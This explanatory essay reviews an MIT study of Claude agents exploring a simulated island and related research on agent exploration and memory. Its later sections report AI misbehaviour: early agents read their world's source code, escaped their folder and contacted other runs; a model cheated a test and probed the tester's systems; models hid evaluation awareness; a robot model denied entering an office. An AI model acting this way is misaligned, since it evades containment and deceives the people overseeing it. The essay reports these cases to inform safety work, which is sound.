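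A body speed of 20 metres per second is illustrative but realistic. A jump raises the body about 6.7 metres, and agent 1 was already falling by 0.35 seconds, so its body must have averaged at least about 19 metres per second on the way up. The body moves fastest just after take-off, which is why early throws went highest.

The rule also fits the standing throw. The body carries a block above its head, at a height that one newcomer read as about six metres. Adding 13 metres gives a peak of about 19 metres, close to the 19.55 that agent 1 measured.

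### How the designers missed it

The researchers described the island world in general terms to Codex, and its model, GPT-5.5, wrote the program. Their description didn't mention inherited speed, but GPT-5.5 added the term for it more than 700 lines into the script.

Adding some of the body's speed to a throw is sensible. A ball thrown from a moving car also keeps the car's speed, though it keeps all of it rather than 35 percent. The added term has no effect when the body is standing still, so someone who tested the command only that way would have no reason to look for it.

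According to Wright, the designers deliberately left the Spire just out of reach. A term they hadn't asked for brought its top within range of a throw from the ground. Anyone who has an AI model write a test environment could end up with a similar shortcut in a task meant to be hard.

Cloos and colleagues write that the agents gained "knowledge of the world that its designers lacked". That is true, although the designers could have learned the same thing by reading their own program. The researchers had blocked the agents' access to the program. In early runs without this barrier, some agents read the source code, from which they could have learned the rule without throwing anything.

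The discovery was also easier than rock-shattering in one respect, because agent 1 was trained on human writing, which includes the idea that moving things keep their motion. It therefore had a likely explanation as soon as it saw the extra height. It still had to find out whether the island worked that way, since many games ignore this part of physics.

### Seven agents or six

Seven of the thirteen agents recorded the technique, but the researchers credit only six with discovering the principle. The count of seven comes from the model judge's table of recorded activities, which includes any agent that combined jumping and throwing for extra range or a better angle.

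The smaller number comes from a separate, stricter search of transcripts and memories. An agent counted only if it stated that the body's velocity passes to the object and ran a test that distinguished this from simpler explanations, such as a higher point of release. The seventh agent presumably used the technique without explaining it or without testing the explanation.

Agents 2 and 13 met the standard in hour 5, agent 1 in hour 6, agents 9 and 10 in hour 13, and agent 5 in hour 23. Agent 5 had suggested the right explanation in hour 6 but then abandoned it, so it did not confirm the explanation until seventeen hours later.

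Agent 9 began by testing whether a block thrown in mid-jump inherits the jump's upward velocity. It compared throws from the ground and from the air with the same settings. At a throwing speed of only 0.3 metres per second, the block peaked at 8.77 metres when thrown from the ground and at 25.62 metres when thrown in mid-jump, which was higher than agent 1's hardest standing throw. Agent 9 later threw a block while falling, and it peaked at 8.07 metres, slightly below the throw from the ground. The agent advised its future self to use very low speeds in mid-jump to avoid overshooting a target.

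None of the thirteen agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the thirteen on Claude Haiku 4.5 made the discovery, but they had only ten hours on the island. Only three of the thirteen Opus agents made it within ten hours, so the evidence of a difference between the models is weak. If the model made no difference and three of the 26 Opus and Sonnet agents were going to succeed, all three would be Opus agents about 11 percent of the time. If the Haiku agents are also counted, the figure is about 3 percent.

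An agent with a reason to look may need much less time, as agent 1's edited copy may have when it had to reach the Spire without the note.

### The agents as experimenters

Cloos and colleagues compare the agents to young children, whose play some developmental psychologists have likened to scientific inquiry. Agent 1's work on the throw supports the comparison. It noticed that a result didn't fit and checked its earlier figures. It then chose a test for which its explanation and the obvious alternative predicted opposite results, and wrote down its prediction before running the test.

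The researchers also describe an agent that reached a ledge that should have been too high for it. The agent then removed one of the blocks it had climbed from and tried the same move again, changing one thing and keeping the rest the same, as in a controlled experiment. By comparing the two attempts, it estimated the greatest height its body could climb in the simulation.

The agents were less careful with quantities. Agent 1 labelled the 0.10-second delay "OPTIMAL", although that was the shortest delay it had tried and shorter delays had kept producing higher peaks. An earlier throw might well have gone higher. Some of its trials had also failed because it didn't pick up the block or the jump didn't work.

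Agent 1 also never measured what share of the body's speed the block inherits. Agent 9 recorded in its semantic memory file, under the tag *verified*, that the block "fully inherits" the body's velocity, but the code passes on only 35 percent. Agent 9's tests had shown that the body's motion matters in both directions, but not how much of it the block inherits.

Agent 9's formula for a block's peak height has a related weakness. It adds a fixed 12 metres for the jump and 2 to 8 metres for the throw. The code instead adds the agent's speed to the throw's, and the height depends on the square of the total, so the same throw adds more height when the agent is rising faster. Under ordinary gravity, throwing at full speed instead of just letting go adds about 11 metres for a standing agent and about 18 for one rising at 20 metres per second. The formula may work for throws like those the agent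 measured, but it would be inaccurate for very different ones.

The clearest failure is one agent's explanation of why the ring seemed to travel farther than other objects. The agent concluded that the ring's stable shape kept it from tumbling and gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The island has no aerodynamics, though the explanation is plausible in the real world, where flying rings do go a long way. The agent had compared measurements that weren't comparable. The launch rule doesn't depend on an object's shape, so a block and a ring launched from the same point with the same settings should follow the same arc until one of them hits something. Throwing both that way would have revealed the mistake in under a minute.

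With both the ring and the mid-jump throw, an object went farther than expected and the agent explained it using familiar, ordinary physics. Agent 1 then looked for a result that could disprove its explanation of the throw, but with the ring, the agent accepted an explanation because it fit the numbers it had. The researchers conclude that the agents are less reliable at "distinguishing what the evidence establishes from the mechanism they imagine".

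No one knows how often the agents' experiments led to true conclusions. The search for the throwing principle covered every Opus, Sonnet and Haiku run, but it was for one correct discovery, and false ones weren't counted. The researchers could estimate the error rate by randomly sampling the claims the agents tagged *verified* and checking each against the island's code, as they did for agent 1's.

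## How this differs from other ways of learning before a task

Agent 1 learned to throw from a jump before anyone gave it a task that needed the technique. Psychologists observed something similar in rats almost a century ago, and AI researchers have since tried many ways of letting machines learn before they get a task. These methods differ mainly in who decides what is worth trying and where the learning is stored. On the island, the agents chose their own activities, and what they learned was stored in text files.

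### Rats that explored without food

In 1929, the psychologist Hugh Blodgett reported an experiment in which hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with six junctions. One group found food at the end every time. A second group found none until the seventh day, and a third found none until the third day, though these rats got food later in their home cages. The rats kept making many wrong turns while the maze held no food, but their errors dropped sharply soon after they first found some.

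Many psychologists then believed that an animal learns an action because a reward follows it. If so, the unfed rats should have learned little and should have improved as slowly as beginners once food appeared. The sudden drop in errors suggests that they already knew much of the layout but had no reason to use it. Blodgett called this latent learning.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a 14-junction maze. One group of rats found food every day, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. A day after first finding food, the third group made about as few errors as the first group. The rats that never found food improved only slightly.

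The island study is similar in that its agents gain experience without a reward before they receive a goal. It has no group of agents that spend the thirty hours practising the later tasks, the equivalent of the rats that found food every day.

The comparison with latent learning in rats also fails in other ways. The experimenter who builds a maze sets the one useful thing to learn, the way through, whereas the island agents chose which of many possible skills to pursue. Their learning also wasn't really latent, since they used new techniques as soon as they had them. Agent 9, for example, spelled its name with blocks it had made by throwing the rock. Eko's model also started with knowledge of towers, basketball and experiments, whereas a rat has no such background knowledge of mazes.

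Tolman and Honzik had to use a rat's errors to infer what it knew, because the learning was in its brain, whereas the MIT team could read Eko's files.

Both experiments also show how hard it is to remove every incentive. A rat that got no food still got out of the maze by reaching the end, which critics saw as a small reward. Eko had a persona that loved exploring and a message asking it to continue.

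### Rewarding surprise

In reinforcement learning, an agent can't improve until it happens to earn a reward, which may take very long in a large world. Deepak Pathak and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with an extra reward for surprise. Their agent played video games, and one part of it turned each screen into a list of numbers, called features. Another part took the current features and the agent's action and predicted the features of the next screen. The agent's reward for a step was

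*r* = (*η* / 2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists, and *η* scales the reward. If *η* is 1 and the prediction is off by 0.4, the reward is 0.08. If the prediction is off by 0.8, the reward is 0.32, so doubling the error quadruples the reward.

As the agent sees more of a place, its predictions improve and the reward there shrinks, which pushes it to go elsewhere. With no other reward, one of these agents learned to get through more than 30 percent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

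Some things are unpredictable but not worth watching, such as leaves moving in the wind. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the features on a separate problem, working out from two successive screens what action the agent had taken. Features that are good for this tend to leave out anything the agent can't affect.

This doesn't help when the agent controls something random. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent switch it to a random picture. The agent could never predict the next picture, so changing channels kept earning a reward, and the agent took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

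Throwing a rock on the island is a little like watching that television, because the number of new blocks varies from throw to throw. An agent rewarded for surprise might keep throwing the rock because it couldn't predict the number. Eko's agents had no such reward, and they generally used the blocks to build something.

One remedy, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues had explored by 2007, is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors, because predictions of a random screen never improve. In another, which Burda's group introduced later in 2018, the agent had to predict the output of a second network whose random weights never changed. That network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the agent can learn to predict it, and familiar screens stop being rewarding. The method beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game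 in which rewards are rare.

Researchers now also reward language-model agents for exploring. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) listed checkpoints for each of their simulated worlds, such as places to reach and objects to find. The reward is the share of checkpoints the agent finds, so finding 12 of 40 earns 0.3. A random screen can't trap the agent, because the agent earns nothing for finding the same checkpoint twice. But someone has to know the world well enough to define the checkpoints.

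The experiments covered household chores, school science and crafting. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, either on tasks alone or on a mixture with one exploration run for every five task runs. The model trained only on tasks succeeded 73.9 percent of the time when it went straight to the task and 73.5 percent when it could explore first. Mixed training raised these rates to 77.2 and 79.5 percent, so it helped even when the model did not explore first.

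An agent can also learn from predictions without using them as a reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from expert demonstrations, such as someone booking a flight on a website. At each step, the agent tries several actions the expert didn't take and records what happens. It might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The researchers train the agent first to predict these results, then to imitate the expert. In a second version, the agent explains why the expert's action was better than its own, and the researchers train it on these explanations.

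Across eight environments, both versions did better than imitation alone and could match or beat it with at most half the demonstrations. The agent chooses which alternatives to try, but the expert's path determines where it tries them.

All of these methods store what the agent learns in the model's weights, which can make a skill quicker to use than one the agent has to look up.

### Agents that set their own tasks

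Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, stored what it learned as programs instead. It played Minecraft using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Voyager used one prompt to have GPT-4 propose the next task, with the aim of discovering as many different things as possible. The prompt listed what the agent was carrying, what was nearby, and which tasks it had completed or failed. The researchers called this way of choosing tasks an automatic curriculum.

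GPT-4 then wrote a program for the task, ran it in the game, and revised it in response to errors. GPT-4, prompted separately, checked whether the task was complete. If it was, the agent saved the program in a skill library with a description, so it could find the program again and build larger ones from it.

When the researchers replaced the curriculum of tasks with a random one, the agent discovered 93 percent fewer kinds of item. In a new world with an empty inventory, it finished four set tasks, such as making a diamond pickaxe, faster with its library than without it.

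Eko also kept useful programs, but nobody asked it to build a library. GPT-4 had learned a lot about Minecraft from the internet, including which tools a player needs first, whereas no guide to the island existed.

Cloos and colleagues consider *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* the earlier work closest to theirs in architecture, because its agent set its own tasks and kept a memory file between runs. That agent used Qwen3-4B and worked in the folder that held its source code, where it could list, read and write files. The prompt encouraged it to be curious and explore the folder.

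Left to itself, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for checking perfect and square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and the researchers attribute the choices to the model's training data. The agent explored the folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and even then it often got stuck rereading the same files.

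It also repeated tasks because it failed to record that it had finished them, or recorded a result without the task. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record each task with the action it took and the outcome. On the island, Agent 12's list of past drawings may have had a similar effect.

Eko's greater variety may come largely from its model, since Opus 4.7 is far more capable than Qwen3-4B. The surroundings probably matter too, because an agent placed in a folder of source code is likely to write more code. The earlier study was qualitative and had no later test, so it can't show whether the notes made the agent better at any task.

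### Notes from real tasks

Several recent studies do measure whether an agent's notes help it later, but in many of them the agent learns from tasks that people chose for it. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an agent wrote short lessons after each task on simulated websites, including shops and forums. A language model that couldn't see the right answer judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the agent drew lessons from both successes and failures. For each new task, the agent looked up the most relevant lessons.

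ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 percent, while a rival method that stored routines from successful runs reached 44.1 percent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReasoningBank raised the rate from 41.7 to 46.3 percent, while the rival method did slightly worse than no memory.

An agent that learns this way starts with no notes, so its first users get little benefit. In *PREPING*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this with Agentic Context Engineering, a method in which an agent keeps revising a playbook of advice as tasks arrive. Their tests used AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps that agents operate by writing code. On its standard tasks, the agent succeeded 69.6 percent of the time without a playbook and 80.4 percent with one. But over the first ten tasks, it succeeded only 74.4 percent of the time with the growing playbook.

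Experience with real tasks can also make an agent worse. In *Daedalus*, Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of learning from such experience on office workflows, where an agent without notes succeeded 31.7 percent of the time. The rate fell to 26.3 percent with Agentic Context Engineering and 19.1 percent with ReasoningBank.

### Exploring or practising before the first task

Preping, a method from Choi and colleagues, is meant to give an agent useful notes before its first real task. One model invents practice tasks, another attempts them, and a third rejects tasks that were impossible in the environment. The first model also keeps a record of what the agent has practised and what it has found in the environment, so that new tasks are varied and realistic. The agent draws its notes only from tasks that the third model accepts.

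They compared Preping with free exploration, in which an agent tried out the apps without a task and then wrote notes in the same way. Exploration barely helped on AppWorld. The average score was 53.1 without notes, 54.7 after exploration without guidance, and 55.6 when the agent also had a reminder of what it had already tried, compared with 70.2 for Preping.

Exploration was more useful on a test of calling software functions correctly. Scores rose from 33.8 without notes to 46.1 after unguided exploration and 53.1 with Preping, so unguided exploration alone produced almost two-thirds of the improvement. An agent can learn how one function behaves by trying it, but many AppWorld tasks need a long sequence of steps that an agent is unlikely to try without a purpose. Choi and colleagues describe the unguided exploration as often shallow and repetitive.

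Inventing tasks isn't enough either. When the researchers removed the checks and the records, Preping's success rate on AppWorld's standard tasks fell from 83.7 to 47.8 percent, below the 69.6 percent for an agent without notes. Restoring the check for impossible tasks raised it to 78.2 percent.

Edy and colleagues go further by testing each note before they keep it. An explorer invents a task and completes it to make sure it is possible. A second agent then attempts the task. If it fails, another model writes a note with advice, and the agent tries again from a fresh start. The note is revised after each failure and enters memory only if the agent then succeeds three times in a row. The explorer makes the task harder if the agent never fails, and easier after eight failures.

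Three successes in a row are much less likely to happen by luck than one. If an agent would complete a task 40 percent of the time anyway, useless advice has a 40 percent chance of passing one trial but only a 6.4 percent chance of passing three in a row.

Edy and colleagues also built the method up in stages on AppWorld, which shows where the benefit comes from.

| What the notes came from | Success rate on AppWorld (%) |
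|---|---|
| No notes | 44.3 |
| One long exploration | 35.7 |
| Ninety shorter explorations | 38.7 |
| Attempts at self-set tasks | 54.5 |
| The same, with advice tested by repeated success | 59.0 |
| The complete method | 60.2 |

In *Daedalus*, notes from exploration alone made the agent worse, even after ninety sessions. The largest gain came when the notes drew on attempts at tasks. Free exploration on the island often included such attempts, so this result doesn't necessarily count against it. Agent 9's notes on climbing the Spire, for example, came from repeated attempts at a goal it had set itself. "Free exploration" can therefore mean anything from trying one function after another to pursuing a difficult project for hours.

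How much an agent benefits from exploring also depends on its model. Ye and colleagues let various models explore for up to 100 steps without a task, then gave a summary of what each found to an untrained Qwen3-4B, which attempted the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 percent of the checkpoints on average, and its summaries raised Qwen's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 found 49.3 percent, and its summaries raised the rate by 2.0 points. Five smaller models found between 12.6 and 30.9 percent, and their summaries lowered the rate by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Eko's model, Opus 4.7, is a successor to the best explorer in that comparison, so the island study probably tested free exploration under favourable conditions.

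Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues (2026) also used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *Studying Without a Syllabus*. It could study a new environment in any way and leave behind notes, indexes, programs or anything else that might help. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, then did tasks in six areas, including legal documents, data analysis and AppWorld.

Haiku scored 4 to 11 points higher out of 100 in all six areas after Opus had studied without further guidance. The researchers compared this with a shortened version of Preping, and each method did better in three areas. They also tried spending $50 on study instead of $1 in three areas, which clearly improved results only for the legal documents.

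All three teams used AppWorld, but they used different models and scored it differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study | No notes | After exploration or open study | After self-set practice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 53.1 | 54.7–55.6 | 70.2 |
| Edy and colleagues | 44.3 | 35.7–38.7 | 60.2 |
| Samuel and colleagues | 57.6 | 68.8 | 64.5 |

In the last row, the difference between open study and practice tasks is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. In the other two rows, open study did far better than exploration, perhaps because Opus 4.8 was a better explorer, or because it was free to invent its own tests and studied with the aim of preparing for another agent's work.

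### What is new about the island study

The methods in this comparison answer the two questions about choice and storage quite differently.

| Method | What determines what the learner tries | Where the learning goes |
|---|---|---|
| Maze without food | The maze and the rat's own movements | The rat's brain |
| Reward for surprise | A formula chosen by engineers | Weights |
| Early experience | Expert demonstrations and the model's alternatives | Weights |
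| Voyager | A prompt asking for the next task | Programs |
| Lessons from real tasks | The people who supply the tasks | Notes |
| Self-set practice tasks | Models instructed to invent useful practice | Notes |
| Eko | The model, with a curious persona and requests to continue | Notes and programs |

Eko had no reward and no required step for proposing tasks. Choi's and Ye's exploring agents also had no assigned task, but Ye's were told to gather as much useful information as possible, and Samuel's agents knew that another agent would rely on their work. Eko's instructions didn't mention a later test. Its agents spent many hours on star patterns and monuments, which would be an odd way to prepare for a test, but they still learned techniques that helped later.

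The study is also unusual in testing which notes mattered. Most of the other studies compare whole sets of notes or whole methods of writing them. Edy and colleagues do test individual pieces of advice, but on the practice task each one came from. Cloos and colleagues erased a belief after the thirty hours and measured the effect on four tasks the agent hadn't been preparing for.

A note can pass one of those tests and fail the other. Agent 1's note about throwing in mid-jump would probably pass a test like the one in *Daedalus*, because it is true and makes a throw onto the Spire much faster. Only a test on other tasks could show that the agent got more objects onto the Spire without the note.

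## What free exploration costs and where it is safe

Cloos and colleagues estimate that the models for all the runs in their paper cost about $8,000. They don't give a price per run, but it can be roughly calculated from the number and length of the runs.

| Runs | Agents | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 13 | 30 | 390 |
| No persona, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 15 | 30 | 450 |
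| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 10 | 260 |
| Later tasks, experienced agents and newcomers | 26 | 4 | 104 |
| Tests of edited and intact notes | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| All runs | | | 1,324 |

That comes to about $6 an hour, or $180 for thirty hours on the island. This averages models with very different prices, and Opus 4.7 probably cost more. Opus agents account for 764 of the hours, so thirty hours with Opus would have cost at most about $310, which assumes the other models cost nothing. The estimate covers only the models, not the researchers' work building the island.

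### When exploring pays for itself

A team only has to run the exploration once, because the notes are ordinary text files that it can copy to any number of agents. Agent 1's note about throwing in mid-jump saved it about eighteen minutes each time it had to get a block onto the Spire. That note alone would make up for the thirty hours of exploration after about a hundred such tasks. Agent 1 also wrote down many other techniques, so an agent with varied work on the island would make up the time sooner.

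Time saved is a poor measure of exploration's value when newcomers can't do the job at all. For someone who needs ten five-block towers, a cheaper agent that builds only two is little help. In the one-hour test, eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two such towers, and one built sixteen. Only two newcomers built more than two, and the better of them built six.

The result of a single run is unpredictable, however. Five experienced agents built no more five-block towers than the original twelve blocks allow. When asked to build one tower as tall as possible, two experienced agents reached only four blocks, lower than any newcomer. Copying those two agents' notes to a hundred others would probably have made them all worse at building.

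One safeguard is to run several explorers and test them before copying anything. At $6 an hour, one attempt at each of the four tasks costs about $24 per agent, and running and testing thirteen explorers costs roughly $2,700.

But a useful test requires some idea of the later tasks, and someone who has that can also let agents practise for them. Choi and colleagues got much better notes from practice tasks than from free exploration. Samuel and colleagues found that a model could write useful notes after about $1 of study, although in different environments. Thirty hours of free exploration makes most sense when agents will do a lot of work that nobody can yet describe.

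That world also has to stay the same. The island's rules never changed, but a company's software update can make a correct note false. Long notes also make every later task take slightly more compute, because each agent processes the whole semantic memory file at the start of every session.

### Robots and live software

These sums leave out the harm that mistakes can do, and on the island there was almost none. When agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a block in the sea, the hourly reset brought them back. Agents jumped off platforms, walked into walls and threw a rock about to see what would happen. A robot that explored like this could break itself or its surroundings, or hurt someone.

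Cloos and colleagues are interested in uses beyond the island. They designed Eko to control a body in various environments, and one of them, Daniela Rus, is a roboticist. But they argue that agents shouldn't improvise while driving in traffic or operating factory robots, and that agents, like children, need playgrounds where they can explore safely. Wright makes a similar point, jokingly comparing the experiment to leaving a self-driving car in London to work out the rules of the road, but without the casualties.

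Eko's model can already operate a real robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat robot-dog tasks that teams of Anthropic employees had done less than a year earlier. The model worked without human help and was about twenty times faster than the fastest team. Ilie and colleagues add that language models are still far from solving robotics, and that a runaway robot dog almost rammed into one of the teams in the original experiment.

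A model can do well on set tasks like those and still be unsafe to leave on its own. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were hypothetical and in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings and acted much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

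Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so these are not real-world rates. But the cause they describe still suggests that free exploration is risky on robots. An agent explores an unfamiliar place to find out how it works, so it is bound to misunderstand the place at first.

An agent could explore a simulation first and take its notes to a real robot, but some of those notes would be wrong. Agent 9 correctly recorded that dropping from a ten-metre platform on the island does no damage, but the same fall could destroy a real robot. Agent 1's throwing technique wouldn't work on a real robot either, because it depends on a rule that GPT-5.5 added to the island's code. Eko also received the exact position of every object, which a robot has to estimate from cameras and other sensors.

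Software is easier to copy than a factory, so a company could let an agent explore a copy of its booking system, filled with invented customers, and pass the agent's notes to agents that work on the real one. If an agent tried the refund command in the live system to see what it does, it would refund a real customer's money, and wiping the agent's conversation afterward wouldn't reverse the refund.

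Some games offer a middle option, where an agent can't count on a reset to restore what it loses, but its mistakes don't injure anyone. Google DeepMind (2026) is working with Fenris Creations, which makes the space game *EVE Online*, on AI systems that learn continuously from experience. Hilmar Pétursson, who runs Fenris, describes the game as "a sandbox of lasting consequences".

### Early runs without isolation

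Free exploration is safe only if the agent stays inside the environment it is given. In the early runs, before the MIT team isolated the agents, some read the island's source code, and some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment. Some also found other runs in progress and started interacting with them.

The agents needed no special skill at breaking out to do this. Coding assistants routinely look through folders, so an agent built from one can explore a neighbouring folder as easily as an island. In the published instructions, the researchers tell agents to work only inside their own folder. If the early agents had the same instruction, some of them ignored it.

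Any of these discoveries could have compromised the results as well as the containment. An agent that had read the code could know about rock-shattering without throwing the rock, and its notes would look as if it had learned this by exploring. Agents that met could pass on techniques and false beliefs, so the thirteen agents would no longer be independent cases. An agent that believed researchers were studying its behaviour might invent games because it expected them to want games.

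In the main experiment, the team therefore sealed off each of the thirteen agents in what programmers call a sandbox. Some press coverage gets this wrong. The opening summary of Amprazis (2026), *Τι κάνει μια AI όταν την αφήνεις μόνο του σε ένα νησί*, says that the thirteen agents read the code of their world and realised they were in an experiment, and calls this the most worrying finding. This happened only in the early runs, and the later scores come from different agents.

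A model that can reach systems outside its environment may do so even when it has an assigned task. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage. Unlike that model, the early island agents had no assigned goal, but agents without one still need to be isolated.

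### Agents that suspect a test

Even in a sandbox, a model may guess that it is being tested, and searching the transcripts might not reveal this. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the version before Eko's model. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The model before it identified evaluations 72 percent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions.

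Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, explains that a model that can deceive and can recognise a test may appear harmless during the test and behave differently in real use. Good behaviour in a playground is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The island study gives no sign that Eko was hiding anything. A more likely problem is that an agent may be more inventive, or more theatrical, when it suspects it has an audience.

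Agents can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real setting as a simulation. The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents use computers and a group chat to pursue open-ended goals. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, agents in the project more often assumed they were in training or a test by late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the correct date and added "in this simulation". If an agent that is free to explore in simulations mistakes a live system for one, it might try things there that it would otherwise avoid.

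### Exploring and following instructions

Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that chooses its own activities may follow instructions less well and be harder to oversee. They want it to behave like a child who can play freely in the right place and follows instructions elsewhere. They warn that training an agent only to play could upset that balance, so they recommend that developers combine play with existing safety training and add monitoring and containment.

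The startup Emergence has described how the balance can fail in long simulations, which it ran with agents on several companies' models. According to Fortune (2026), the agents running on xAI's Grok committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. Emergence's chief executive, Satya Nitta, and the simulation's other creators concluded that over long periods agents start to explore the limits of their environment and sometimes find ways around the rules. This is the company's interpretation of its own simulation, so it is a reason to test for the problem but doesn't prove that free exploration causes it.

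The island study can't settle how much free exploration interferes with assigned work, because the agents had no task during the thirty hours. The closest case is the newcomer in the tower test, which went exploring once it thought its task was done. Its rock throws gave it more blocks but also knocked over one of its finished towers. On the island, it only had to do a little rebuilding, and the exploration was clearly worth it. An agent that experimented in the same way after finishing a job on a company's database might not be able to repair what it broke.

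The comparison with a child also assumes that the agent can tell a place to play from a place to work, which the AI Village agents sometimes could not. It is safer for people to enforce that distinction outside the model, by controlling which files, networks and machines the agent can reach. The early runs support this well, since the team solved the problem with a sandbox and didn't have to rely on the agents' judgement.

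Monitoring is harder to apply outside the playground. On their project page, Cloos and colleagues let anyone replay an agent's full thirty hours beside its transcript to find out what went wrong and when. But the researchers needed a model to review all 390 hours, and it did so after the runs had ended. With a robot or a live system, someone would have to notice the problem in time to stop it.
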